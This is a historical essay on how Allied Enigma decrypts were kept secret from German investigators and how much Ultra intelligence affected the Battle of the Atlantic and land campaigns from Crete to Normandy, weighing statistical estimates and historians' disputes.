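A later clue came from a prisoner in North Africa, who said the British and Americans were working together, using a very large "park" of punched-card machines. Meyer thinks this was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody followed it up. In 1943 or 1944, two Polish officers in a camp at Hamburg volunteered that their bureau had read Enigma for several years before the war. They could not describe the method either and did not know whether the work had continued in France. The German who questioned them did not press for details.

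Much of this comes from postwar interrogations of German cipher experts, who contradicted one another and had their own reputations to protect. The Germans appear less complacent in captured documents. Late in 1942 the air force's chief signals officer described Enigma as only partly secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. A 1944 army war diary records studies of whether clerks were deliberately choosing message keys that would help the enemy.

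### The navy's inquiry of October 1941

Dönitz became suspicious in September 1941, when convoys began to avoid his patrol lines. On 28 September he learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a refuelling rendezvous off the Cape Verde Islands. He told the Naval War Staff that either the ciphers were compromised or there was treason. The staff reported on 24 October. A Naval Submarine League digest of research by the historian Timothy Mulligan sets out the four pieces of evidence and how the staff explained them:

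| Evidence | The staff's explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September showed U-boats in southern waters | The boats had reported by radio off Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way |
| A British submarine appeared at the rendezvous | A real trap would have involved more than one submarine, so it was probably on reconnaissance |
| The British had captured the U-boat U-570 and a supply ship | The crews had time to destroy the most important papers, and U-570's tables ran only to the end of October |
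| A British routing order of 17 September avoided the U-boats' patrol area | Sightings, direction-finding and good staff work could account for it |

Each explanation was reasonable, because the British did have direction-finders, patrols and agents, and the investigators could nearly always find another possible source. But one of the boats at the rendezvous had named the place in a radio message. The staff noted this without drawing the obvious conclusion that the British were reading the messages. In the month of the inquiry, the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission, and all fifteen convoys avoided the patrol lines.

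The staff made a mistake by dismissing the incidents one at a time. Hut 8 would have added up the evidence, as it did in Banburismus. Suppose each incident was three times as likely if the British were reading the cipher as if they were not. A single incident would prove little, but four independent ones would multiply the odds by 81. An investigator who started with a 1 per cent suspicion should have ended at about 45 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the incidents were not fully independent. A traitor supplying the keys would have produced the same pattern, so the calculation could not have shown that codebreakers were responsible.

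After the inquiry, the staff could not rule out betrayal, so they allowed only eight naval commands and six flotillas to use Shark, the new U-boat key. The Germans were guarding against the wrong threat, but precautions such as the fourth rotor still made the codebreakers' work harder.

### The later warnings

In February 1943 Dönitz asked again whether the cipher was secure, and the staff again concluded that it was. In August the Germans found that Allied forces had appeared at every U-boat rendezvous over several days. That same month an agent in the Navy Department in Washington reported that the Americans were reading the orders to U-boats. According to Meyer, German military intelligence considered this agent its best in Washington. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, says U-boat command logged the warning and did little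 about it.

The German navy preferred to blame treason and radar. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, finds that investigators used flawed methods and credited the Allies above all with superior equipment for locating submarines. Allied radar was improving and helping to sink German boats, which gave the Germans stronger reason to believe this than the false rumours about radar that the Allies are often said to have spread. A better candidate for a planted story is the report Dönitz received from a "special source" in December 1941 that the crew of U-570 had destroyed the cipher papers before surrendering. Mulligan thinks the news may have come in coded letters from prisoners, but that British intelligence may have let it through or even supplied it.

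In March 1944 the Allies sank a submarine and a tanker at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean without a proper cover story, and the German navy began to give individual U-boats their own cipher settings. It conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read its ciphers for a short period in 1943, but thought they could have done so only with captured or betrayed keys.

### Why the secret survived

Luck played a large part in keeping the secret. Some captured Poles knew that Enigma had been broken but not how. Others who did know how were arrested on the Spanish border, but the Germans never identified them. Bertrand, the French officer who had worked with the Poles, was also arrested but revealed nothing about Enigma. Meyer thinks that a few more interrogations, or better use of the ones that took place, might have changed everything.

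Ratcliff puts more weight on German organisation than on the machine. The navy apparently did not know what the army had learned about the Poles, and the high command's cipher experts did not know about the agent in Washington. Meyer traces the second gap to a 1940 order from Hitler that restricted secrets to those who needed them. German secrecy thus kept anyone from putting the clues together.

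The Germans were capable of discovering that Enigma was vulnerable. In 1944 the navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine, and within months he showed how to recover the key from a crib. By February 1943 an engineer had designed a rotor ring with adjustable notches, which would have made the rotors turn less predictably, and a factory was ready to produce it. Officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. The first of the 12,000 rings they eventually ordered were nearly finished when the war ended. Meyer believes any one of several such changes could have ended the Allied success.

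The British and German navies were both slow to accept that a cipher they relied on had failed. Ratcliff contrasts German complacency with the Allies' continual improvements to their ciphers, but the B-Dienst read British convoy orders from 1941 until June 1943, when the Allies changed the cipher.

Allied discipline gave German investigators innocent explanations, which they accepted, and kept Ultra out of the signals the B-Dienst could read. That discipline broke down several times, in the Mediterranean in March 1943 and at the U-boat rendezvous that summer and in March 1944, but the Germans kept using Enigma. Meyer therefore questions the belief behind the strict rules, that a codebreaking success is lost once the enemy learns anything about it. The Germans knew from 1939 about the Polish success against Enigma and went on using the machine. Meyer also points out that the secret's survival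 does not prove the rules were right.

That is a fair criticism of the stricter rules, such as the one about pads for army headquarters, but a weaker argument against cover in general, because commanders could not tell which lapse would finally convince the Germans that Enigma had been broken. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the B-Dienst, still maintained that Enigma had been secure, arguing that the Allies would never have kept quiet about breaking it.

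## The Battle of the Atlantic

In *Enigma* (2025), the economist Jens Oehlen counts about 2,750 merchant and passenger ships sunk by German submarines during the war. Most were sunk in the North Atlantic, on the supply routes to Britain. When Bletchley decrypted a U-boat's position, the Admiralty could send convoys around it or send ships and aircraft to sink it. Rerouting was safer for keeping the codebreaking secret, because German investigators had little to explain when a convoy never met a U-boat. Encounters that never happened are also hard to count, and historians still disagree about how many ships rerouting saved.

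### Patrol lines and diversions

A wolf pack started as a line of U-boats searching for a convoy. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a secret US Navy study from the early 1950s, explains how Dönitz placed these lines. By the end of 1941 his staff knew roughly when convoys sailed and which routes they used. They could estimate a convoy's position to within a day's run (150 to 200 miles) along its route and 500 or 600 miles from north to south. Ten boats spaced 15 miles apart could sweep that area in about two days in good weather.

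Headquarters moved the lines by radio as new information came in. Once a boat found a convoy, it reported every contact and every loss of contact, and headquarters repeated the reports to the other boats. A long chase could produce scores of messages in a few days. Dönitz might have found more convoys by spreading his boats thinly, but he believed he would sink more ships by sending as many boats as possible against one convoy. The boats also needed radio to arrange meetings with the submarine tankers that refuelled them. Refuelling allowed a Type VII, the most common U-boat, to stay on patrol for 32 to 36 days instead of an average of 16 to 20.

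Suppose ten U-boats 15 miles apart form a line 135 miles long, and a convoy is heading for the middle of it at seven knots. If the convoy turns 45 degrees, it moves sideways at about five knots. The Operations Evaluation Group calculated that a U-boat searched a strip roughly 10 miles wide, so the convoy has to pass more than five miles outside the last boat. It must move about 73 miles sideways, which takes about 15 hours. A day's warning of the line's position is therefore enough to avoid it, provided the line stays where it is. But U-boats on the surface were faster than convoys, so if the Germans learned of the diversion, they could move the line across the new route.

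### Convoy SC 48

Convoy SC 48 left Nova Scotia for Liverpool on 5 October 1941. Oehlen traces its progress from an account by the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer. On the morning of 12 October Bletchley found the key for 10 October, and from 08:30 its staff were deciphering and translating that day's messages. At 10:40 they told the OIC that four U-boats threatened the convoy. At 11:10 the British advised Washington to reroute it, and by 13:15 the convoy had its new orders.

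Less than five hours passed between the first translations and the change of course. The messages were two days old, but the positions in them were still good enough to act on.

On 15 October U-553 met the convoy by chance, and the U-boats sank at least three ships. Bletchley decrypted the instructions to U-553 and the boats around it 26 hours too late. This case shows how the system worked and how a delay could defeat it, but it doesn't show how many ships the first diversion saved, because the convoy might have slipped past the four U-boats without it.

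### The Shark blackout

*The Battle of the Atlantic* (Keegan, 2007) puts the delay in reading the main naval key at no more than 36 hours from August 1941 until the U-boats switched to the Shark key in February 1942. Bletchley then could not read their messages for more than ten months. Shipping losses rose sharply, to 129 ships in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August. Oehlen finds that U-boats sank ships at two to three times the earlier rate during the blackout.

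Much else changed while Bletchley could not read Shark, so the effect on shipping losses is hard to isolate. The United States had just entered the war, and Dönitz sent his boats to its coast, where the US Navy did not form convoys for the first six months of 1942. Ships there sailed alone with few escorts and almost no air cover, and many would have been easy targets even if Bletchley had been reading Shark. More U-boats were also at sea.

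A fairer comparison starts in the summer of 1942, when the coastal campaign had become less rewarding and Dönitz returned to the North Atlantic convoys. By then the B-Dienst was reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the Allies had introduced in June 1941 and used for convoy messages. Senders encoded a message as number groups from a code book, then disguised the groups by adding further numbers. Keegan says the Germans were reading 80 per cent of the cypher's messages by December 1942.

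Reading a message did not always help the Germans find a convoy. The Operations Evaluation Group used the B-Dienst's captured weekly reports to count the North Atlantic convoys on which the B-Dienst had useful information within about a week. The last two columns give losses in the campaign against those convoys.

| Period | Convoys | Convoys with useful German decrypts | Ships sunk | U-boats sunk |
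|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1942 | 100 | 37 | – | – |
| January 1943 | 16 | 10 | – | – |
| February 1943 | 11 | 5 | 36 | 10 |
| March 1943 | 15 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| April 1943 | 17 | 11 | 20 | 10 |
| May 1943 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 34 |

Keegan writes that new British precautions left the B-Dienst without intelligence from 15 December until February. The count of ten convoys in January does not fit this account and is probably better evidence, because it comes from the Germans' own reports.

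### Both sides reading

Bletchley broke back into Shark in December 1942, and in January the Allies moved some convoys off their usual routes. The U-boats made only one contact in the first two weeks of the month. In his war diary for 15 January, Dönitz called it inexplicable that the British had kept to nearly the same routes for six months.

The advantage did not last. The Germans learned from decrypted Allied messages that the Allies had started using a more southerly route, and by 19 January Dönitz had positioned a group of U-boats across it. Two weeks later, U-boats sank 12 ships from convoy SC 118. By March Dönitz had about 70 boats in the area, twice as many as in December, so a convoy diverted around one group was more likely to run into another.

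The worst losses came that month. The B-Dienst had useful information on 14 of the 15 convoys, while Bletchley could not read Shark for several days after the Germans changed their weather code. When the Allies diverted convoy HX 229, the Germans read the order and Dönitz cancelled instructions he had issued a few hours earlier. His boats sank 22 ships from HX 229 and the nearby SC 122. American codebreakers saw how quickly he had reacted and concluded that he must be reading the Allied cipher.

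The Operations Evaluation Group could measure what the B-Dienst contributed because it knew which convoys the Germans had information about. Between July 1942 and March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943, U-boats found 49 per cent of those convoys and 26 per cent of the others. To allow for the numbers of convoys and U-boats at sea, it used this formula:

contacts = Q × (convoys ÷ area of sea) × days spent on patrol by all U-boats

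Q is the area that one U-boat effectively searched each day. It was about 1,750 square miles for convoys on which the Germans had no useful decrypts and 2,850 for those on which they did. For convoys that Dönitz used decrypts to target, it was 4,450.

The study concluded that German decrypts led to the loss of about 100 Allied ships. U-boats sank 162 ships from the 98 convoys for which the Germans had useful decrypts, and 101 ships, or 0.6 per convoy, from the other 168. At that lower rate, the 98 convoys would have lost about 59 ships, or 103 fewer, which matches the study's estimate. The estimate may be too high, because U-boats chasing one convoy could not attack another. Without decrypts, they might have sunk more ships from the other 168 convoys.

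The campaign turned in May 1943. The B-Dienst still had useful information on 17 of 20 convoys, yet the Germans lost 34 U-boats and sank only 19 ships. Of the 60 U-boats lost from February to May, surface ships sank 27, land-based aircraft 30 and carrier aircraft three. A change in the codebreaking balance therefore cannot explain the German defeat that month, although decrypts helped the Allies decide where to send their escorts and aircraft.

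On 24 May Dönitz ordered nearly all his boats out of the North Atlantic. The Allies read the order the next day. They moved aircraft carriers from protecting convoys to hunting U-boats farther south, and diverted the convoys between the United States and Gibraltar so successfully that the U-boats found none of them in June. That month the Allies also replaced the cipher that the B-Dienst had been reading.

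### Oehlen's measurements

Oehlen examines what happened to individual U-boats after the Allies read their positions. He collected 43,272 decrypts of U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945 and used software to extract the boat, the time and whether the message gave a position. In a check of 100 decrypts, the software found 42 of the 47 that gave positions and flagged none of the others. He matched the decrypts to the 676 U-boats that went on patrol in those years. On average, a boat spent 112 days on patrol, had its position revealed on 11 of those days and sank about one merchant ship.

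His first test uses the German habit of keeping the same rotor order for two days. From November 1943 to the end of the war, Bletchley took about 30 hours on average to find a Shark key, but was eight hours quicker on even dates, when the rotor order carried over from the day before. U-boats hit 23 per cent fewer merchant ships on those dates. U-boat losses showed no similar pattern.

This result is weaker than it looks. Even on the easier days, Bletchley usually needed more than 24 hours, so much of the benefit should have come on the following, odd date. Oehlen also finds a similar difference in the number of ships hit during periods when the Allies could not read the cipher. Codebreaking cannot have caused that difference, though it was not statistically significant and was only 6 per cent of the much higher losses in those periods. He treats the two-day pattern as suggestive and relies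 mainly on his second test.

For each day, Oehlen's second test compares the U-boats whose positions the Allies learned from that day's messages with boats on patrol whose positions had not come up that day or in the previous five days. It follows both groups from five days before to five days after. Oehlen combines the comparisons for all the days into one estimate, a method economists call a stacked event study. He allows for differences between boats and for anything that affected all of them on a particular day, such as a general change in the campaign.

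Before the messages, the rates at which the two groups sank ships moved in parallel. Afterwards, the boats whose locations were revealed sank 0.72 fewer ships per 100 boat-days than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. Oehlen describes this as a fall of about 80 per cent, because the average for all boats was 0.89. Messages that gave no location had almost no effect on sinkings.

Revealed U-boats were only slightly more likely to be lost. After five days, their chance of having survived was 1.1 percentage points lower, or about one extra U-boat sunk for every 90 revelations.

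### Did the Allies hold back?

Oehlen thinks the Allies deliberately attacked fewer U-boats than they could have, to avoid making the Germans suspicious, and he builds a model of that choice. The Allies first decide how many U-boats to try to sink. Luck raises or lowers the result. The Germans see only the result and decide whether to pay for a better cipher. If they do, the Allies lose their advantage in the second period. The best number for the Allies to aim at in the first period is:

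s = H × [1 − β(H − L) ÷ 2φ]

H is the number they would choose with decrypts if secrecy did not matter, and L is the number they would choose without decrypts. φ is the width of the range over which luck can move the result, and β is the weight they give to the future.

Suppose H is 10, L is 4, φ is 12 and β is 1. Luck can then add or subtract up to 6 boats. Without decrypts the Allies could never sink more than 10, so sinking more would reveal the codebreaking. If they aim for 10, they have a 50 per cent chance of going over. Under the formula they should aim for 7.5, which cuts that chance to 29 per cent.

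Three predictions follow. First, the Allies should hold back less when luck plays a larger part: if φ doubles to 24, the best target rises to 8.75. Rerouting was harder to detect than attacks because Dönitz knew how many U-boats he had but not how many merchant ships he should have sunk. Second, the Allies should hold back less as the end of the war approaches and the future matters less. Third, they should hold back more where keeping the source matters more. Oehlen takes this to mean that the British, who depended on the Atlantic for supplies, would be more careful than the Americans.

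The results fit all three predictions. Decrypting a U-boat's position greatly reduced sinkings by U-boats, whatever the size of the ships at risk, but made U-boats only slightly more likely to be lost. This added risk to U-boats was greater in 1944 and 1945 than before, and greater in waters Oehlen assigns to the Americans than in British waters, where it was too small to be statistically significant. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's submarine tracking room, later said the British had been very cautious with Ultra and the Americans more aggressive. Oehlen finds that nearly all the extra losses were among boats whose commanders had better than average records, which suggests the Allies chose their targets.

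But a shortage of ships and aircraft would produce much the same results. If the Allies could hunt only a few U-boats, they would choose the most dangerous ones, and they would sink more as their forces grew and their radar improved. Oehlen acknowledges this but replies that British land-based aircraft were close to the U-boats in British waters, so a shortage of forces does not easily explain the weak effect there.

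Knowing a U-boat's position did not make it easy to find. U-860 reported its position on 9 June 1944, and the Allies read the message the next day. A carrier group was already looking for the boat, but its aircraft did not sight it until 15 June. They sank it that day, after the captain had resurfaced to give his gunners more practice. That was six days after the message, at the edge of the period that Oehlen examines.

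The Operations Evaluation Group found a much stronger effect when the Allies had forces ready. In the mid-Atlantic in the summer of 1943, U-boats whose positions the Allies had recently read had a 2.0 per cent chance of being sunk each day, compared with 0.6 per cent for the others. Over five days the difference is about 7 percentage points, against Oehlen's 1.1. This estimate rests on only five sunk boats, all in an area where American carriers were hunting. Still, it suggests that having ships and aircraft in the right place mattered at least as much as willingness to take risks. The model also assumes that the Germans drew sensible conclusions from their losses, but their investigators explained away suspicious incidents one by one.

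### The estimate of 421 ships

To estimate the total effect, Oehlen multiplies 0.0072 ships a day by six days and by 7,443 revelations, which gives 322 ships saved by rerouting. He then simulates what would have happened if decrypts had never helped to sink a U-boat. The daily chance of losing a boat on patrol falls from 0.68 to 0.57 per cent, and about six more boats are at sea on an average day. By the end of the war, U-boats spend 5,200 extra days on patrol, during which he estimates they would have sunk another 99 ships.

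Together these make 421 ships saved. U-boats sank 601 in the same period and area, so he concludes that decrypts reduced losses by about 40 per cent. He estimates that this saved about 6,700 lives and $16 billion in shipbuilding at today's prices. By comparison, the codebreaking cost about $1.1 billion, which is Smith's minimum figure for the whole of GC&CS and excludes American spending.

The main doubt is why a U-boat's position was in a message. A boat might report after using up its torpedoes, or because it was going home. Headquarters might send it to a new position, and it would spend the next few days travelling. In each case it would sink fewer ships even if the Allies never read the message. The similar trends before the message do not rule this out, because a boat's situation could change on the day of the message.

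Oehlen repeats the test without messages that mention a convoy, and the results barely change. He also reweights the comparison boats to resemble the revealed ones, which tended to be farther west. Neither check accounts for boats that were leaving their patrol areas. A better test, which the main analysis does not include, would compare messages that Bletchley read within a day with those it read a week later. Both kinds came from U-boats that had a reason to signal, but only those read within a day could have helped a convoy avoid the boats.

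The figure of 80 per cent also needs care, because the average of 0.89 includes days when decrypts were already reducing sinkings. Adding back Oehlen's 322 ships raises the average to about 1.3, which makes a fall of 0.72 about 55 per cent. The proportional effect of a single decrypt is then smaller, but his estimate of 421 ships does not change.

A convoy that avoids one U-boat may then meet another. If that second boat is in the comparison group, the difference between the groups overstates the number of ships saved. Oehlen gets similar results when he leaves out comparison boats within 500 kilometres of a revealed one. But a seven-knot convoy covers that distance in less than two days, so excluding them removes only part of the bias.

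The simulation also assumes that both sides would otherwise have behaved as they did. U-boat production and the rate at which boats went on patrol stay at their historical levels. But Dönitz might have kept his boats in the North Atlantic after May 1943 if they had been more successful, and the Allies might have moved aircraft and escorts there sooner if their losses had been heavier. Oehlen notes that the simulation leaves out the effect of sinking submarine tankers, which would raise his estimate, and the shrinking number of targets as more ships sank, which would lower it. He assumes that such omissions roughly cancel out or do not matter much.

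As a check, he compares German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones in the four months before and after December 1942. The Germans sank about 32 per cent fewer ships than the comparison predicts. This is similar to the 40 per cent estimate, but Italian and Japanese submarines fought largely in other waters, and Dönitz often blamed Atlantic weather in his diary for missed convoys early in 1943. The estimate is therefore best treated as plausible, with a wide margin of error. The evidence that the boats sank fewer ships after revealing their positions is stronger than the evidence for the exact total.

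### Escorts, aircraft and the sceptics

Dönitz returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes in September 1943. The Allies were soon reading his messages promptly, while the B-Dienst had useful information on only four of 87 convoys up to March 1944. The Operations Evaluation Group compared this period with the second half of 1942, when the Germans had decrypts and the Allies did not. After allowing for the number of boats and convoys, it found that U-boats located convoys about two-thirds as often as in the 1942 period, but sank only about one-sixth as many ships.

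Each contact led to only about a quarter as many sinkings as before. Rerouting alone cannot explain this, because it would have reduced contacts and sinkings by about the same proportion. Better escorts, aircraft and weapons are the obvious explanation, although intelligence could also help the Allies reinforce a threatened convoy. According to the study, nobody could work out how much each factor contributed.

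Keegan also stresses how much the Allies could detect without codebreaking. They had sonar from the start of the war, and from 1942 short-wavelength radar and equipment that let ships take bearings on U-boat signals. Their aircraft covered more and more of the ocean. U-boat crews in a patrol line usually knew only what their lookouts could see and what headquarters radioed to them.

The American historian Clay Blair argued that writers had exaggerated the whole U-boat threat, pointing out that more than 99 per cent of ships in convoy arrived. Oehlen's figures are consistent with that. Over the whole war, a ship in the main convoys had a 0.8 per cent chance of being sunk on each voyage. The risk was 0.62 per cent when the Allies were reading the U-boats' messages and 0.95 per cent when they were not.

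Those risks are small for one voyage but add up over many. A ship that made twelve voyages would have had a 7 per cent chance of being sunk at the lower rate and an 11 per cent chance at the higher one. Other conditions also differed between the periods, so decrypts do not explain the whole gap. Blair's figure leaves out ships that sailed alone, which made up about half of all losses. The figure is good evidence against the idea that codebreaking saved Britain from imminent starvation, but it does not show that codebreaking saved few ships.

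### The dispute over 1941

Oehlen sees little change in losses when the Allies first read U-boat messages in 1941, and suggests that they needed time to learn how to use the intelligence. Rohwer believed that rerouting convoys saved hundreds of ships in the second half of that year. Hinsley's monthly averages also show a large fall in losses, totalling about 970,000 tons over six months, or roughly 180 ships of average size.

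Oehlen and Hinsley disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Oehlen describes a graph of monthly losses, on which the peaks of 1942 make earlier changes look small. He also looks for a sudden change after May 1941, whereas Hinsley's averages include June, when regular reading had only just begun, in the earlier period. Finally, Oehlen counts ships that sailed alone, which the Admiralty could not reroute as easily as convoys, so convoy losses may have fallen more than the total.

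Rohwer's estimate depends on how many ships the U-boats would have sunk without the decrypts. Germany was building more U-boats, so even steady losses could mean that rerouting was working. But Germany also moved boats to the Mediterranean, which would have reduced Atlantic losses anyway. Oehlen's event study cannot settle the question because the decrypts it uses begin in December 1942. The Operations Evaluation Group's measure of how often U-boats found convoys would be a better test for 1941 because it accounts for changes in the number of boats and convoys at sea.

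## The land campaigns

The Admiralty could use a decrypt by ordering a convoy to change course. A general who learned where the enemy would attack still needed the troops, aircraft and fuel to stop the attack. Ultra therefore made a large difference in some land campaigns and almost none in others.

### From Norway to Greece

In the spring of 1940 Bletchley broke a key that the Germans used only for the Norwegian campaign, as well as two air force keys. But the British could not yet interpret the decrypts properly or deliver them safely, so Ultra did nothing to prevent the Allied defeats in Norway and France.

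In March 1941 GC&CS opened a direct service to the British headquarters in Cairo, and this service too began badly. *The Battle of Crete 1941*, a study critical of Ultra, quotes Frank Birch's history of the work. Birch wrote that Hut 3's officers were so nervous about their secret that they averaged no more than one signal a day in the first month. They chose messages haphazardly and did not clearly separate what the Germans had written from their own guesses.

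Decrypts about the German build-up against Greece had been arriving since January. According to Hinsley, they might have shown that no force Britain could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack, but the British decided to disregard them. When the Germans invaded in April, their air force reported by radio how far the German army had advanced, and these reports helped the British retreat in good order.

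### Crete

On 6 May 1941, two weeks before the Germans invaded Crete, Bletchley sent the outline of their plan to Cairo and to the island. Parachute troops would seize the airfields at Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo, then more troops would arrive by air, and supplies and further units would follow by sea. Freyberg received a longer summary on 13 May and a message on 19 May giving the next day as the date of the attack.

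The summary mixed German orders with British estimates without distinguishing them. It forecast 30,000 to 35,000 men, including 10,000 by sea. In fact, about 22,000 came by air, and only two battalions set out by sea, in small sailing vessels.

About 9,500 Germans landed by parachute and glider on 20 May, and more than 1,800 became casualties that day. But the New Zealanders holding the hill above Maleme airfield wrongly thought they were too weak to stay, and withdrew during the night. A German pilot landed early the next morning and found that part of the airfield was no longer under direct fire. Troop carriers then came in at about twenty an hour, and by 1 June the Allies had lost Crete.

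Bletchley was little help once the battle had begun. It missed the German messages about the first day's losses and the decision to send reinforcements to Maleme. On 21 May it reported to Cairo that the Germans could use the airfield, but the signal carried a note that Freyberg had not been told. Meanwhile, an Australian intercept unit on Crete was picking up German reports from Maleme, mostly unencrypted, but Freyberg's intelligence staff were not trained to assess them.

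*The Battle of Crete 1941* concludes that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra. British commanders had chosen to defend the three airfields and the harbour at Suda Bay before any decrypt named Crete as the target. Hinsley thinks Ultra's warning raised German losses enough to make the victory hardly worth winning. The early choice of positions weakens his claim, because many of the losses occurred when parachutists landed among troops who would probably have been there anyway.

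However, the summary of 13 May also showed that the threat was much greater from the air than from the sea. Freyberg's son Paul wrote in a biography that his father saw at once that he had placed his troops wrongly for an attack from the air. NZHistory's *The Controversies* criticises Freyberg for leaving the ground west of Maleme unguarded. It also reports that the historians Antony Beevor and Callum MacDonald accuse him of misreading a signal on 21 May. They say he expected an imminent landing from the sea and so delayed a counter-attack on the airfield until it was too late.

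In *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to The Spectator, Paul Freyberg replied that his father had understood the intelligence but that General Wavell, the commander in Cairo, would not let him act on it. Gilbert blames the Secret Intelligence Service for that order. The order did not reflect a universal rule, since the British commander in Greece had used Ultra without a second source a month earlier. The evidence cannot settle how well the elder Freyberg read his messages, because *The Battle of Crete 1941* can confirm the delivery of only three of the signals to him.

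### Rommel's supply ships

General Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army in North Africa depended on fuel and ammunition shipped across the Mediterranean. From the end of June 1941, Bletchley regularly read the cipher that the Italians used for this shipping, which they produced on a small Swedish-designed device called a Hagelin machine. Bletchley produced 600 decrypts from this cipher that July and 4,000 in July 1942. Decrypts of German air force Enigma, and for some periods army Enigma, added information about what Rommel's troops needed.

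The British could then send aircraft, submarines and warships against particular convoys, many of them from Malta, an island base between Italy and Libya. Hinsley gives these rates of loss:

| Period | State of Malta | Axis losses |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the British offensive of November 1941 | In use as a base for attacks | Rising from 20 to 50 per cent of ships sailed |
| First half of 1942 | Neutralised by Axis air power | Value of the shipping decrypts cancelled out |
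| Second half of August 1942 | Resupplied | 33 per cent of cargo and 41 per cent of fuel |
| October 1942 | Resupplied | 45 per cent of cargo |

The losses of 1941 kept Rommel from continuing his advance towards Egypt and weakened him before the British attacked in November, in Operation Crusader. Bletchley was reading army Enigma at the time, so the British also had Ultra intelligence on his formations' movements. By the end of the year they had forced him back to El Agheila, about halfway along the Libyan coast.

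The first half of 1942 is the best test of what the decrypts could do alone. Bletchley was reading more Italian messages than before, but Germany had sent aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean, and the British squadron at Malta had run into a minefield in December 1941 and lost two ships. The British still knew when convoys were sailing but could no longer do much to stop them.

Historians disagree about how much credit Ultra deserves for the sinkings. Boog (1996), in *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo*, calls its role in finding the ships decisive. O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013), in *The Other Ultra*, dispute this for the two months before the battle of Alam Halfa. In a passage quoted in *New article on ULTRA in the Med* (2013), they argue that the decrypts were not always accurate or timely. They also say Hinsley credits Ultra with sinkings that were unrelated to codebreaking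 or involved ships not bound for Africa.

They add that Italian naval codebreakers often read simple messages from British aircraft in less than an hour. The Italian naval headquarters passed on the results almost at once, which often offset the advantage Ultra gave the British. Hinsley's percentages are therefore better evidence of how badly the attacks hurt Rommel than of how many ships Ultra helped sink.

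### The leak from Cairo

According to Hinsley, the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, Colonel Bonner Fellers, from January to June 1942. The British let Fellers see a great deal, and he reported it to Washington by radio. Rommel called him "the good source".

A HistoryNet article describes cables in which Fellers reported how badly Axis bombing had damaged Malta and predicted that the island would surrender unless supplies got through. In June the British sent convoys to Malta from both ends of the Mediterranean and planned raids on Axis airfields to protect them. Fellers had cabled news of the raids to Washington, and the eastern convoy turned back. The Italian battle fleet was also at sea, so the leak was not the only reason.

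The CIA's *Lost Keys El Alamein* dates the leak earlier. It says that the attaché, whom it calls Garrulus, reported every British movement during the fighting of November 1941, and that this is why Rommel always did the right thing at the right time. But Rommel lost that battle, so if he was reading the cables by then, they did not make up for his shortage of supplies.

Rommel also got good battlefield intelligence from Signals Intercept Company 621, which listened to British units in the field. Modern War Institute counts the company and the Cairo cables among the reasons for his success. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Capture Unit 621*, Rommel lost the company on 10 July 1942, when Australian troops attacked at Tel el Eisa, near El Alamein. He had lost the Cairo cables only weeks before.

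### Gazala and Alam Halfa

In April 1942 Bletchley recovered one of Rommel's army keys, and the British learned roughly a month in advance that he would attack at Gazala in Libya towards the end of May. They did not learn how he planned to attack. Until midway through the battle, they were reading his army messages at least a week late, and he won decisively.

From the first week of June, Bletchley cut the average delay on both army keys to 24 hours. It also broke a key used between the German army and air force, and from 11 July the authorities allowed staff in Cairo to decrypt that traffic. Hinsley thinks the British commanders then had more timely intelligence, on more subjects, than any other force in a land campaign of the war. They took time to learn how to use it and lost Tobruk in June, but stopped Rommel at El Alamein in July.

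General Auchinleck, who was in command, believed that Rommel would certainly have reached Cairo if the British had not had Ultra. Hinsley agrees, and Campbell, in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, found that most historians held a similar view by 1988. But British intelligence improved at almost the same time as Rommel lost his own best sources, so some of the effect credited to Ultra may have come from his loss of those sources.

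On 17 August decrypts began to reveal Rommel's plan for his next attack, including its approximate date. General Bernard Montgomery, who had just taken over the British Eighth Army, met the attack around the Alam Halfa ridge at the end of the month. Rommel called it off on 2 September, short of fuel after supply ships were sunk in August.

Montgomery had almost exactly as much notice as Freyberg had on Crete, but he also had more tanks and aircraft and a working supply line. His foreknowledge may have affected his dispositions less than it seems. *The Battle of Crete 1941* quotes Ralph Bennett's finding that Montgomery placed his troops 48 hours before he received the intelligence that proved the positions ideal. Ultra probably helped his defence mainly by confirming that he did not need to move them. It had a larger effect on Rommel's fuel, although this conclusion depends on the sinkings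 that O'Hara and Cernuschi dispute.

### After El Alamein

Montgomery attacked at El Alamein on 23 October 1942 with about five times Rommel's strength in tanks and aircraft. He knew from decrypts how the shipping losses had affected Rommel's supplies and manpower, and how Rommel was preparing to defend his position. Hinsley thinks the difference in strength mattered more than the decrypts.

Rommel began to retreat in early November. The Eighth Army followed him across Libya but did not cut him off before he reached Tunisia. Hinsley finds this surprising, because Montgomery was receiving a continuous stream of Ultra. Heavy rain slowed the British in the first days. Montgomery also had some reason for caution, since Rommel had ended his previous long retreat by turning and attacking in January. But the decrypts had shown how weak Rommel was this time, and Montgomery did not take the risks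 that this knowledge might have justified.

A commander on the defensive could often use Ultra more directly. In February 1944 the Allies were holding a small beachhead at Anzio, south of Rome. Decrypts gave them the time, direction and scale of Kesselring's counter-attack, and Hinsley credits this warning with saving the beachhead.

### Normandy

The planners of the Normandy landings had calculated in 1943 how many good German divisions the invasion could survive. By January 1944, before they had useful Ultra from France, other sources had persuaded them to double the length of the front and land a larger force. Decrypts later helped them locate the German divisions. In March, Bletchley broke the Lorenz link between Berlin and Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west. It could also read what Japanese officials in Berlin reported to Tokyo.

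In the second half of May, decrypts showed that the Germans were sending reinforcements to Normandy and the Cherbourg peninsula. The Allies still had time to change the plans for the landings on and behind Utah beach. By the time they sailed, they had correctly identified and located the 58 German divisions in the west, apart from two errors that mattered in the fighting.

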